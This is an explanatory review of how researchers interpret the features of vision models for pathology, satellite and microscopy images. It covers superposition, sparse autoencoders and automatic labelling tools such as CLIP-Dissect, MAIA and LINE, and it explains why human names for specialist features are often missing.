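# Interpreting vision models in medicine, Earth observation and science when human words for their features run short

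## What is being interpreted, and in what ways can words run short?

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and produces an output such as a diagnosis, a land-cover class, or a list of numbers for other software to use. Interpretability researchers try to find which patterns in the image the output depends on, and they usually report each pattern by naming it. Everyday language provides the names for photographs of dogs and cars, but names are harder to find in specialist domains, where images take training to read and are rare in general web data. These domains include histopathology (the study of tissue under the microscope), radiology, Earth observation, cell microscopy and astronomy.

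Most of the features in one system for grading prostate cancer have no name. Pathologists grade this cancer by the architecture of its glands, sorting tumour tissue into Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the most severe. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) built a grader that represents each square of tissue, about 32 micrometres across, with 2,048 numbers. On average, about 48 of them are above zero for each square. Using outlines that pathologists had drawn, the researchers linked 69 of the 2,048 to six known structures, including cribriform glands, which have several holes like a sieve. The other 1,979 have no name, and the network that assigns the grade takes all 2,048 as input.

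People who check such a system need names for its features. A saliency map, a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a prediction, shows a pathologist where the evidence is but not what it is, so it is hard to dispute. If the system labels the same spot as cribriform glands, the pathologist can look at the slide and object that there are none. A name also lets the checker ask whether the pattern is a sound basis for the decision or a shortcut, such as a scanner artefact that happened to accompany cancer in the training data. Similarly, people who use a forest-mapping model on a new continent need to know whether it responds to trees or to something that accompanies trees only in the region where it was trained.

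### From pixels to features

Many current models for these images are vision transformers. The software cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector using the others. A decoder then turns the vectors into a class, a map or a grade. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) points out that many vision tasks share these two stages, the layers and the decoder. Researchers can therefore inspect or alter the vectors before they reach the decoder. In the prostate system, the first stage is UNI2-h, a foundation model for pathology. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data, usually without task labels, and reused for many tasks. A tile of tissue 128 micrometres wide enters UNI2-h as 224 ×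 224 pixels. Zafeiriou and colleagues take the vectors after layer 18 of 24 and average neighbouring ones until 16 remain per tile, each with 1,536 entries.

Each entry is, roughly, the output of one neuron. It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one concept, meaning a property of an image that a person can recognise and apply consistently, whether or not it has a name. Some neurons do. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons for curves and for dog heads in InceptionV1, an older classifier of photographs. They also described one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images they generated to excite it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no subtle property in common. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

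Satellite models have the same problem. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied AlphaEarth, a Google model that describes every 10-metre pixel of land with 64 numbers, called dimensions. They compared each dimension with published maps, whose classes they sorted into 20 groups such as water and cropland. The median dimension matched 12 of the 20 groups, by a fairly lenient test of whether it separates a class from everything else. In their hypothetical example of the harm this could cause, one dimension encodes deciduous forest in the training region and irrigated cropland elsewhere. A forest map built on that dimension would label the irrigated fields as forest, and a safeguard that flags pixels unlike the training data may miss the error because the fields look like forest on that dimension.

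The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treat a feature as a direction in the space of vectors. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. A neuron is a direction along one axis. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store many more features than it has neurons if it tolerates some interference between them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues by counting that when there are more features than neurons, some features must share a neuron.

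Elhage and colleagues' smallest demonstration trains a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features are present most of the time, the network gives the two most important ones an axis each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, it stores four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a value of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for the two far ones. The network sets negative values to zero but leaves the 0.31 as noise, which is tolerable if two features seldom occur together.

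Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Large models do have polysemantic neurons, as we would expect if they used superposition, but that they use it remains a hypothesis.

### How a sparse autoencoder takes the mixture apart

If the vector is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, one can try to recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. It rewrites a model's internal vector as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. In the notation of Benson and colleagues, with e the model's vector of D numbers and z the code of M numbers, where M is larger than D:

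z = S(W_enc e + b_enc)

ê = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖e − ê‖²

The first line computes the code. W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc a learned offset, and S a sparsifier that sets most entries to zero. The second line rebuilds the vector from the code. Each column of W_dec is one direction of the dictionary, and the matching entry of z is the strength of that direction in this image. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared distance between the original e and the rebuilt ê small.

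In an invented example with two neurons, gland edges lie along (1, 0), ink along (0, 1) and tissue folds along (0.6, 0.8). These directions are the columns of W_dec, W_enc is its transpose, both offsets are zero, and S keeps only the largest entry. One patch has the vector (3, 0.1). Multiplying by W_enc gives (3, 0.1, 1.88), so the code is (3, 0, 0), the rebuilt vector is (3, 0), and the squared error is 0.01. Another patch has the vector (3, 4.1). Multiplying by W_enc gives (3, 4.1, 5.08), so the code is (0, 0, 5.08), the rebuilt vector is (3.048, 4.064), and the squared error is 0.0036. The code distinguishes the gland edge from the fold, which the first neuron cannot do on its own because its value is 3 in both patches.

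Designs differ mainly in the sparsifier. The oldest sets negative entries to zero and adds a penalty on the sum of the code to the loss. TopK keeps the k largest entries in each vector. BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest across a batch of B vectors, so a crowded patch can use more features than a plain one. The prostate system expands 1,536 numbers to 2,048, with 48 active on average. Benson and colleagues mostly expand AlphaEarth's 64 numbers to 1,024, with 16 active. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that sparse codes can be expected to yield concepts because a whole dataset spans many concepts while a single image contains few.

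Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work rather well on photographs. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) scored units of CLIP, a model that rates how well an image and a text match, by how much the images that activate each unit resemble each other. The best raw neuron reached 0.01. The best SAE unit reached at least 0.57 when the dictionary was no wider than the original layer, and 1.00 when it was 64 times as wide. People who were asked which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing agreed with the score 79% of the time. However, the unit scores above are for the best units, not typical ones, and the resemblance is measured with another general-purpose image model. On tissue slides, the score would be only as good as that model's ability to tell tissue patterns apart.

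A more serious concern is that an SAE feature can look tidy without being anything the model has learned. Benson and colleagues found that 88% of the SAE features in active use on AlphaEarth matched at most one of their 20 groups, compared with a median of 12, and most of those features matched none. But in a control whose dictionary directions were random and fixed, 89% of features also matched at most one group. A feature that is active on under 2% of pixels will rarely match several broad classes, whatever it responds to. Learning the dictionary did improve reconstruction, leaving 2.7% of the variance unexplained against 22% for the random one. Zafeiriou and colleagues add the known problem that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn different features.

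The autoencoder produces features numbered from 1 to M, without names. To name feature 1,207, somebody has to look at the images that activate it and decide what they share. When there are thousands of features, researchers often use automatic labelling, in which software writes the names. The software is usually a vision-language model (one that relates images to text). The names come from a concept vocabulary, which is whatever set of names is available. It can be a word list, a clinical lexicon, or everything a language model can generate.

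### Images that are not photographs

Vision-language models learned mostly from captioned pictures on the web, and specialist images differ from those in several ways. Images of stained tissue are the most similar, with the same three colour channels as a photograph, but their colours come from dyes, usually haematoxylin and eosin, and vary with the laboratory and the scanner. They also have no natural up or down. A whole slide can contain billions of pixels, and a model receives one small square at a time, while a pathologist moves between magnifications.

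A radiograph has a single grey channel that records how much of an X-ray beam passed through the body. Nearer objects in a photograph hide those behind them, but in a chest radiograph the ribs, heart and lungs overlap, so each may contribute to the same grey value.

Cell micrographs do not fit the three-channel colour format that software made for photographs takes. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026) describes Cell Painting, a staining procedure in which a fixed set of fluorescent markers lights up different parts of the cell, such as the nucleus, the mitochondria and the outer membrane, and the microscope records five or six channels. The large RxRx3 collection holds six-channel images of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels at 16 bits, according to *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025). *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy* (2026) trains a generator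 on all six channels but converts the images to red, green and blue for evaluation by taking weighted sums. Reducing six channels to three loses information, so some cells that differ in the original come out the same colour, and a tool that takes only the converted image cannot name the difference.

Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mission Critical* that machine learning should treat satellite data as a distinct modality. Tessera, the second model that Benson and colleagues examine, takes a year of data for a single 10-metre pixel, in ten optical bands and two kinds of radar echo, and no data from neighbouring pixels. Its input is closer to a set of curves than to a picture. The standard labelling procedure, in which a language model reads the sentences that activate a text feature, does not work here. Benson and colleagues write that the meaning of a pixel has to come from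 maps of what is on the ground, so they compared features with 14 such maps instead of using a language model.

### Three ways for a name to be missing

In a tool gap, the field has a word for the pattern but the general-purpose tool lacks it. Dermatologists, for instance, have terms for what they find in dermoscopy images, which are magnified pictures of skin lesions. When the labelling study *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) moved from everyday photographs to such images, it replaced its general CLIP models with WhyLesion-CLIP, a version made for skin lesions. Because the word already exists, the natural remedy is to train the tool better or give it a better word list.

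It is harder to say how much this gap is to blame for poor labels. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since overtaken, name features from tissue and satellite images and then use those names to predict where the features were active. It scored about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. But it did no better on computer-generated faces, for which it surely had the vocabulary, so ignorance of the field cannot fully explain the poor labels.

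In the expert gap, experts see a pattern but lack a settled term for it, or they disagree on where the term applies. In the prostate study, three pathologists outlined nine structures on each sample, and three of the structures ended up without named features: compressed or angular glands, glomeruloid glands and single cells. Two or more pathologists had marked each of these on at most 1,362 squares of tissue, compared with at least 3,956 for each of the others. The counts alone do not show whether the structures are rare or the pathologists disagreed about them. Probably both played a part, since Zafeiriou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which pathologists often disagreed near the boundaries between patterns. Better software does not help here, because there is no agreed answer for it to learn, but more pathologists and sharper definitions may help. Until then, labels can record the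 disagreement, as in this study, where the training target for each structure was the fraction of pathologists who had marked it.

In the discovery gap, the model responds to a pattern that no human has yet noticed. Elhage and colleagues chose not to define features as properties that people understand, because a protein-folding model might well find a chemical structure that nobody understands at first. Olah and colleagues found a small example in a model trained on photographs. Some neurons puzzled them until they saw that each one responds to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They had not expected this feature, which they named the high-low frequency detector. Cell microscopy may hold many more such features, since Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025), in *Towards scientific discovery with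 dictionary learning*, work with models that detect differences between treated cells that even experts find very hard to interpret.

Claims of discovery need care. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs work best for finding unknown concepts, but by "unknown" they mean that the researcher could not say beforehand which concept would matter, so the concept itself may be familiar. An SAE feature that fits no known concept may also be an artifact of the dictionary, as the random control on AlphaEarth suggests.

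To close the discovery gap, researchers have to test the feature before it has a name, for example by ablation, which means setting it to zero and measuring how the model's output changes. If the feature passes, people can try to learn to see the pattern themselves, and only then can they name it. A lexicon or a panel of experts voting on existing terms can't close this gap.

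## How do automatic tools name a feature, and what must they already know?

A labelling tool takes a feature and a stock of images and returns a word or phrase. It needs a supply of candidate names and a way to test which one fits. Most of the tools below label single neurons, but they need little more than the feature's activation on each image, so they work on SAE features too. The designs from 2017 to 2024 are now dated, though newer tools still use parts of them. Over those years, researchers labelled less by hand and relied more on general-purpose models for knowledge of the subject.

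### Names from a fixed list

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, built the first such tool from photographs whose contents already had outlines and names. Their collection, called Broden, covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. The software runs every photograph through the model and records where in the picture a neuron responds and how strongly. It keeps only the places in the top 0.5% of that neuron's activations. Then it compares this region with the outline of each concept by intersection over union (IoU):

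IoU = (pixels in both the region and the outline) / (pixels in either)

The neuron gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is so low that a neuron can count as a cat detector even when half of its region lies outside the cats. For example, if the neuron's regions cover 1,000 pixels in all, the cats cover 5,000, and they share 500, the IoU is 500/5,500, or about 0.09.

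Bau and colleagues asked people whether the names fitted, using neurons for which an earlier set of human descriptions had held up. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, people accepted 71% of the tool's names and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the tool's names and 82% of the human ones. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to Broden, which had too few colours and textures to describe what those neurons detect. So a fixed list could be too short even for photographs. They also warn that a neuron scores badly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks. Broden covers everyday scenes and surfaces, and includes no tissue or radar images. To use the method on tissue, somebody has to outline the tissue first, as the pathologists did for the prostate system.

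Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for outlines. The tool uses CLIP to turn every image and every word on a list into vectors, and takes the inner product of each pair as the measure of how well they match. It also records how strongly the neuron responds to each image. Then it looks for the word t that best fits B, the set of images that activate the neuron most:

score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

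Here p(t | B) is the probability, estimated with CLIP, that the word describes the images in B, and p(t) is the probability that it describes the top images of any neuron in the layer. Subtracting the second term penalises words that fit almost everything, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The version that worked best gives the top 100 images gradually decreasing weights, so B needs no exact cutoff.

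The list is normally the 20,000 most common English words, and the names depend heavily on which list is used. Oikarinen and Weng tested the tool on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so the right name for each output neuron is the name of its class. They scored how close the tool's names were in meaning to the right ones, with 1 meaning identical. Using the same neurons, images and CLIP model each time, the average score was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with the ImageNet class names.

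The tool can sometimes name a concept that is missing from its image collection. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the photographs with a collection that has no dogs or birds, it still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. This works because CLIP rates certain pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, for example, as slightly more similar to herons than others. The method therefore depends on what CLIP has learned about the subject. Oikarinen and Weng write that it works well only on concepts and images that CLIP handles well, and that it may not work without changes on a network that classifies astronomical images. They suggest using a CLIP-like model trained for the field, as the dermoscopy study mentioned earlier did with WhyLesion-CLIP.

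### Names that a model writes

Some neurons can't be described in a single word. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. The paper's tool, MILAN, describes each neuron with a phrase, based on the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. To build MILAN, the researchers paid crowd workers to describe such sets of images for 20,000 neurons from seven networks, with three workers describing each neuron. They trained a captioning model on these 60,000 descriptions to estimate p(t | B) and a language model on the same text to estimate p(t). They then chose phrases using much the same formula as above.

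MILAN therefore learned to name features from crowd workers' descriptions of photographs. For unfamiliar concepts, it sometimes gave a wrong name, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. At other times it gave a vague phrase, such as "similar color patterns", or described the surroundings instead of the marked region. In *CoSy*, a benchmark for neuron labels, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) also attribute MILAN's limitations on other tasks to this dataset.

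The crowd's descriptions are also an unreliable standard. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) measured how similar in meaning several tools' labels were to these descriptions. Labeling every neuron "depictions" scored higher on average than any of the tools. Bai and colleagues suspect that the workers' descriptions disagree so much that a vague word comes closest to all of them.

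Bai and colleagues' own tool, Describe-and-Dissect, combines three existing models without further training. It finds the images that activate a neuron most and adds crops of their most active regions. BLIP, a captioning model, describes each image and crop, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, proposes five candidate names based on what the captions share. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then makes ten images for each candidate, and the tool feeds these to the network. It chooses a name whose images activate the neuron strongly and resemble the original top images. Testing names on generated images helps to separate the concept from things that merely accompany it in the original photographs. When crowd workers compared four tools on an ImageNet classifier, they chose Describe-and-Dissect's label as the best for 51% of neurons, against 23% for CLIP-Dissect.

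The captions are the tool's main weakness. GPT-3.5 cannot recover what BLIP leaves out of them, and Bai and colleagues expect the tool to miss purely visual properties such as contrast. When a neuron has no clear concept, the tool gives it a generic label like "patterned items". It also missed animal ears, even though that concept has an ordinary name.

Bai and colleagues tried the tool on a network that classifies land cover in satellite images, and it labelled 42% of the neurons in a late layer "fishing". Removing all of these neurons did not change the accuracy for any class, perhaps because they were hardly ever active on satellite images. The label may come from ordinary photographs, since the images used for labelling included ImageNet and Broden. The tool labelled another 30% of the neurons "pink" or "purple", and removing those cut accuracy from 95% to 24%. Bai and colleagues interpret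 these colours as spurious cues. The drop in accuracy shows that the network needs these neurons, but not that they detect pink or purple.

### Agents that run experiments

A person who doubted the label "fishing" would make a few test images and see how the neuron responds. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a vision-language model that automates this process by calling other software. It can fetch the real images that activate a neuron most, generate new images from text, edit existing ones, and read the neuron's activation on the results. To test whether a neuron detects bow ties, for instance, it can have the editor remove the tie from a photograph and check whether the activation falls. It then revises its hypothesis and runs another test. Rott Shaham contrasts this with earlier methods that label in a single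 step (MIT CSAIL, *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*).

The design is still in use. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) kept most of MAIA's tools but let the agent write its experiments as free-form code and replaced GPT-4 with newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact MAIA prompt for vision-language models that run locally. The prompt calls for small experiments of one to three images or edits at a time. After 25 rounds, the software prompts the agent to conclude.

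Many researchers use a much simpler method. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a model receives up to five samples that activate a feature and completes the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". It then receives new samples, only some of which activate the feature, and picks out those that match the sentence. This tests whether the sentence is a faithful label, meaning one that predicts whether the feature is active on new images. Showing the model heat maps of the active regions typically raised the score by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This method needs no image generator, but the model must recognise the pattern both to describe it and to check the description. Meissen and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on tissue and satellite images in broadly this way.

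### LINE, a loop of guesses and drawings

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, use a more rigid procedure than an agent's. A small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, proposes names. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws them. The language model never sees an image, only names and their scores. For each neuron, LINE works as follows:

1. It runs 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the model under study. The five class names with the highest average activation go onto a scoreboard, along with five names drawn at random. LINE then scores these ten again on generated images, so that all scores are comparable.
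2. The language model reads the scoreboard and a list of names that it may not use again. It writes one new name of one to three words, which the prompt requires to relate to the highest-scoring names.
3. The generator draws five images from the template "A realistic photo of a {concept}, {angle}, {lighting}". The software picks the angle and the lighting at random from short lists that include "aerial view" and "studio lighting".
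4. The model under study processes the five images. The score is the neuron's mean activation, s = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅)/5, and the new name joins the scoreboard.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the language model sees the three best names and writes a more general one, which LINE scores in the same way. LINE returns the name with the highest score of all.

For one neuron in a scene classifier, the search began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62, down to "chocolate sauce" at 0.06. The language model's second proposal, "flat surface", scored 0.11, and its third, "weightlifting", scored highest at 1.46. Two later rounds proposed "dumbbell" and "barbell" again, and the summary step produced "table-based exercise", which scored 0.66. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that the search settled on weightlifting and neglected other things the neuron may respond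 to.

LINE was evaluated on the CoSy benchmark, which also uses generated images. CoSy's main measure, the AUC, is the probability that a generated image of the label activates the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen natural image does. A useless label scores about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Across six combinations of network and photographic training data, LINE averaged 0.95, CLIP-Dissect 0.84, INVERT (a tool that chooses among the ImageNet class names) 0.82, and Describe-and-Dissect 0.76. A bug in Describe-and-Dissect's code lowered its results on two of the networks.

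Only part of this result comes from the loop. The language model wrote the winning name for a quarter of the neurons. For the rest, the winning name was a class name already on the starting scoreboard. Skipping the loop and taking the best name on that scoreboard gave an AUC of 0.90, which is still higher than the other tools' scores. Part of the remaining lead depends on LINE and CoSy using the same generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different one, its AUC fell to 0.93.

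They also tested the labels on natural photographs instead of generated images. A separate model similar to CLIP rated how well each photograph matched the label, and they correlated these ratings with the neuron's activations. LINE had the highest average correlation, but it was only 0.047, against 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. So a label can produce images that strongly activate a neuron and still predict little of the neuron's activity on ordinary photographs. Errors in the rating model may explain some of the low correlation, and a single short name can hardly cover a neuron that responds to several things.

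The loop is also slow, taking six to nine minutes per neuron. Drawing the images took 88% of that time. At that rate, running the loop on the prostate grader's 2,048 features would take about nine to thirteen days.

### A tissue feature in the loop

This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose a pathology model has a feature for cribriform glands, the sieve-like structures described earlier. Its mean activation is 6.0 on tissue that contains them and 0.2 on other tissue. Nobody has named the feature yet, and a researcher runs LINE on it with the standard settings.

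The first difficulty is that the starting names come from ImageNet, which has classes for honeycombs and strainers but none for tissue structures. The scoreboard therefore starts with "honeycomb" at 0.9 and "strainer" at 0.7. These scores are hard to interpret because the model has only processed stained tissue before and is now given photographs of everyday objects. Poor starting names can also hurt results for models trained on photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues partly attribute the weak result on a feature that LINE labelled "graduation attire" to unrelated starting names. However, they found LINE fairly robust when they kept only a random tenth of the starting names. AUC fell by at most 0.06, and the language model made up for the loss by writing up to 58% of the winning names. But the features in that test came from networks trained on everyday photographs, whose contents the language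 model and the generator both cover well.

The language model then proposes names. It may well be able to define "cribriform" when asked, but it is given only a list of household objects with holes and is prompted to stay close to the best of them. It proposes "perforated surface", which scores 1.1, and later "lace fabric", which scores 0.8. A MAIA-style agent might propose "cribriform glands" at once, because it can look at the real tissue first.

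Now suppose a pathologist types in "cribriform gland". The generator must be able to draw such a gland as it looks under a microscope. If it draws some other pink tissue instead, the feature barely responds, and the correct name scores 0.3. An agent that suggested the name by itself would face the same problem when it tested the name on generated images.

The prompt template makes matters worse because it specifies a realistic photo of a cribriform gland from a low angle in studio lighting, whereas a slide is a thin, flat section of tissue with light shining through it. The template might steer even a generator trained on many slides away from producing similar images. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed a milder form of this problem with photographs, where the angle and lighting often overshadowed abstract concepts. A template that called for a micrograph with the right stain would be better,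 but someone who knows the field has to write it.

| Name | Where it came from | Mean activation on five generated images (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| perforated surface | language model | 1.1 |
| porous texture | summary step | 1.0 |
| honeycomb | ImageNet class names | 0.9 |
| lace fabric | language model | 0.8 |
| strainer | ImageNet class names | 0.7 |
| cribriform gland | pathologist | 0.3 |

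LINE returns "perforated surface", which is partly right because the glands have holes. However, fat also looks full of holes on a slide, so a pathologist who relied on the label would expect the feature to respond to fat. If it does not, the label is not faithful.

CoSy would not catch the mistake. It would generate images of perforated surfaces, which activate the feature more than tissue without cribriform glands does (about 1.1 against 0.2), and so give the label a high AUC. The correct name would score lower, because CoSy would test it on the same images of spongy pink organs.

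The loop might not run at all for a radar feature, because Tessera takes a year of measurements for one pixel as input, and Stable Diffusion XL cannot generate those. Running the loop would require a different generator that produces such measurements from a text prompt.

Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the language model and the generator must both have learned the concept, which is a bottleneck in fields such as medical and satellite imaging, where good generators may be lacking. They add that starting from ImageNet can leave specialised fields under-represented, and that LINE may rank a concept too low if the generator draws it badly. LINE's parts are interchangeable, so a generator trained on tissue could remove some of these difficulties. Zaigrajew and colleagues also recommend that auditors report the whole scoreboard, not only the winning name. This would at least show the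 researcher in this example that every proposal was a household object or a texture.

### Missing word, missing picture or wrong score

A bad label can have three different causes, and they call for different repairs.

If the right name is never among the candidates scored, the tool is missing the word. Adding the name by hand and rerunning the scoring tests for this. If the name then scores highest, a better word list or a better-informed language model would have been enough. CLIP-Dissect's jump from 0.53 to 0.97 with the right list shows how large this effect can be when everything else works. The test requires a candidate name, so it can't help in a discovery gap.

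A correct name can still score poorly if the generated images do not show the concept. This is why typing in the right name did not help in the invented example. Replacing the generated images with real ones that experts have marked would test for this problem. In the example, the feature's activation would then rise from 0.3 to 6.0, and the right name would score highest by a wide margin. Using marked images brings back the hand labelling that the newer tools were meant to avoid, though a few dozen might be enough to test one name. Bai and colleagues defend generated images by arguing that an explanation should hold for all inputs: a neuron labelled "car" should respond to every kind of car, including ones unlike the training images. That is reasonable as long as the generated images show the named concept.

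Even with the right words and the right pictures, the wrong name can score highest. LINE's score is the mean activation on images of the concept, so it leaves out images where the feature is active but the concept is absent. Suppose the feature averages 6.0 on all cribriform glands and 7.5 on the largest ones. "Large cribriform gland" would then score higher, and a pathologist who trusted that name would not expect the feature to respond to small ones. Results on photographs show signs of this problem. In three of the six combinations that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested, the best starting name correlated better with the neuron's activations than LINE's final name did, even though the final name had the higher AUC. They attribute this to their choice of score and suggest that a different one may work better in practice.

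## How well do general-purpose tools work on specialist images?

The cribriform example used invented numbers, so it doesn't show how often general-purpose tools fail on real tissue. To measure this, researchers have tested whether a language model's labels predict a feature's activity, whether features learned from everyday photographs help with medical questions, and whether image generators can draw disease. They have also tested saliency maps, which need no words.

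### Labels for faces, tissue and satellite scenes

Meissen and colleagues labelled features from three image collections: SynthFace (computer-generated faces), Hancock (slides of head and neck cancer) and BigEarthNet (satellite scenes from ten European countries). They used DINOv3, a general foundation model, to turn each face and satellite scene into a vector, and UNI2, a pathology model, to do the same for the tissue. Sparse autoencoders then converted these vectors into 512 features for the faces and satellite scenes and 768 for the tissue.

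The procedure for each feature has four steps:

1. The software picks some images that activate the feature and some that do not.
2. GPT-4.1 looks at both groups and writes a short label for the one visual pattern that the first group has and the second lacks.
3. GPT-4.1 then receives the label and up to 200 new images, half of which activate the feature. It decides for each image whether the label applies.
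4. The software compares these decisions with the feature's actual activity.

Meissen and colleagues call the result semantic label quality and mostly report it as an F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of the active images that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The published numbers are consistent with an average of two F1 scores, one for the yes answers and one for the no answers. For example, a face feature labeled "Old Wooden Interior Background" scored 43%. It would get this score if GPT-4.1 detected a wooden interior in 9 of 100 active images and in none of 100 inactive ones. F1 would then be 0.17 for yes and 0.69 for no. Guessing scores 50%, so a label that fits only a few of the active images can do worse than guessing.

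The average scores depended on which images GPT-4.1 was given when it wrote the label. Meissen and colleagues tested this in three rounds, and the scores are best compared within a round.

| What GPT-4.1 saw | Faces (F1, %) | Tissue (F1, %) | Satellite (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: one example | 48.2 | 64.3 | 63.4 |
| Round 1: 24 examples | 60.9 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Round 2: best range of activation | 65.0 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
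| Round 2: only the most active images | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| Round 3: no contrast images | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Round 3: random contrast images | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Round 3: generated contrast images | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Using only the images that most activate a feature lowered scores by about six points on both tissue and satellite scenes, but by only one point on faces. The best results on tissue came from images drawn at random from above the 40th percentile of activation. Meissen and colleagues suggest that the most active images in real collections are often outliers. They give the example of a tissue feature for hypochromasia, or weak staining, which may be most active on empty slides. An empty slide is technically weakly stained, but a model shown only empty slides cannot infer that the feature also responds to pale tissue. The most active images also tend to resemble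 each other, so they give fewer clues about what the feature covers. Most of the tools described earlier start from these images and may lose accuracy on specialist images for the same reasons.

The third round tested contrast images, which lack the pattern. Ideally, a contrast image would match an active one in everything except the pattern, so that the language model could not mistake an accompanying detail for it. Meissen and colleagues tried to generate such pairs. If z is the image's vector, v the feature's direction and a the feature's present strength, they compute a new vector

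z* = z + (a* − a) v / ‖v‖²

which has the strength a* that they want. An image generator then draws a picture from the new vector. They do this once with a high target and once with a low one, which gives a pair.

The pairs helped with faces, where a hat or a pair of glasses can disappear while the rest of the picture stays the same. On tissue and satellite scenes, they did worse than using no contrast images. Meissen and colleagues point out that many features there describe the whole image, such as "open water" or "dense cellular architecture", and that it is often unclear what the same image would look like without the pattern. The tissue generator, PixCell, was trained on pathology slides, so training a generator on images from the field does not solve this problem by itself. Searching for real images that differ only in the pattern did not work either. This method scored at most 64.1%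 on tissue and 61.8% on satellite scenes, probably because such images are rare.

### What the label scores leave open

GPT-4.1 did no better on faces than on tissue, so unfamiliar images cannot fully explain the tissue scores. The comparison is imperfect because each collection has its own features, and some features are harder to describe than others.

A check on face images suggests that the features themselves limit the scores. Meissen and colleagues took 14 attributes with known names, such as beards and sunglasses, and found the direction for each in DINOv3's vectors. GPT-4.1's labels for these directions scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the true names. But for 281 of about 510 SAE face features, no label scored above 75%, whether it came from random or generated contrast images. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, labelled the face features about as well as GPT-4.1, scoring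 66.9% against 65.9% when both used random contrast images. We would expect a larger difference if missing knowledge were the main limit on faces. They did no similar check with known names on tissue, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error there comes from missing knowledge.

The other caution is that GPT-4.1 both wrote and judged the tissue labels, and no pathologist confirmed any of them. One tissue feature, labelled "Hyaline cartilage matrix", scored 75%. The score would be just as high if GPT-4.1 had mistaken some other smooth, pale tissue for cartilage both when labelling and when judging. It therefore doesn't show whether the label works for a pathologist, which is what an auditor needs.

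Even a judge that never misread an image could accept a wrong label, as Meissen and colleagues show with a short calculation. Let φ be the feature's F1 score under its true name. Suppose a share c of the images with the true concept also fit the wrong label, and the same share of the images that fit the wrong label also have the true concept. If the feature's errors are independent of this overlap, precision and recall for the wrong label are both about c × φ, and so is F1. With invented values of φ = 0.9 and c = 0.8, the wrong label scores 0.72, which is above the average for tissue. A correct label for a noisier feature could get the same score.

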